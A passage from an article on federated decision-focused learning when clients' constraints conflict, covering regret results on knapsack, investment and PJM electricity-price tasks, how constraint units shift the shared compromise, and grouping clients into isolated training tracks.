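| Knapsack | 90th percentile | 2.41 | 3.73 | 1.78 |
| Investments | Mean | 11.54 | 9.84 | 7.84 |
| Investments | 90th percentile | 17.19 | 22.00 | 12.69 |

As the theory suggests, sharing a model worked better with the curved feasible set, and differences in the clients' limits did little harm there. But the shared model increased regret at the 90th percentile in both tasks.

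A more realistic test used 2025 electricity prices from 19 zones of PJM, an American grid operator. A buyer in each zone had to use weather forecasts to choose the cheapest hours of the next day. The researchers arbitrarily assigned each buyer a daily requirement of 4 to 12 hours. Compared with local training, the shared model reduced regret by 8.2% on average but increased it by 21.2% for the worst-affected buyer. Mixing improved the average reduction to 10.0% and cut the worst increase to 5.8%. But it didn't always give more weight to the better model. In the PEPCO zone, the shared model had a regret of 59.3 and the local model 67.0, yet the buyer gave the shared model no weight and ended with 64.7.

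### Whose limit should give way?

If the clients must share a model and their limits can't be handled in a decision step, at least one client must exceed its limit. By default, the algorithm determines which limits are exceeded and by how much, and the result depends on the units of each client's constraint, as with the worst-client methods. The table shows how the compromise changes if client 1 writes its limit as 10(w − 1) ≤ 0.

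| What the server minimises | w, original constraints | w, client 1's constraint times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Largest violation | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| Sum of squared violations | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Sum of violations | 1.50 | 1.00 |

A client can therefore protect its limit by overstating its violations. Resilient learning has the same weakness unless the federation agrees on units and the cost of relaxing each limit before training. These costs should reflect why each limit exists. If client 2's limit is a legal requirement and client 1's is a preference, the federation can keep client 2's limit strict and relax only client 1's, which allows any w of 1.5 or more. The federation can use multipliers to inform this decision, but a high multiplier isn't a reason to give up a patient's protection.

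Clients may also want to exclude one another for regulatory, competitive or strategic reasons. *A Taxonomy and Resolution Strategy for Client-Level Disagreements in Federated Learning* (Rosendal and Oprescu, 2026) describes a system for this case that trains separate models in isolated "tracks", so a client's updates never reach a track it is excluded from. The system doesn't handle numerical limits, but a federation could use tracks to group clients with compatible limits, which would require fewer models than giving each client its own. The main drawback is that clients in several tracks have to train several models, although reusing parts of models reduces this work.

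Giving each client its own model can't resolve a conflict over a limit that applies to the clients jointly. If five farms together need more power than their shared line can carry, at least one must use less, whichever model it runs. The same is true of a fairness limit on the pooled data, because changing one client's model changes what the limit allows for the others.
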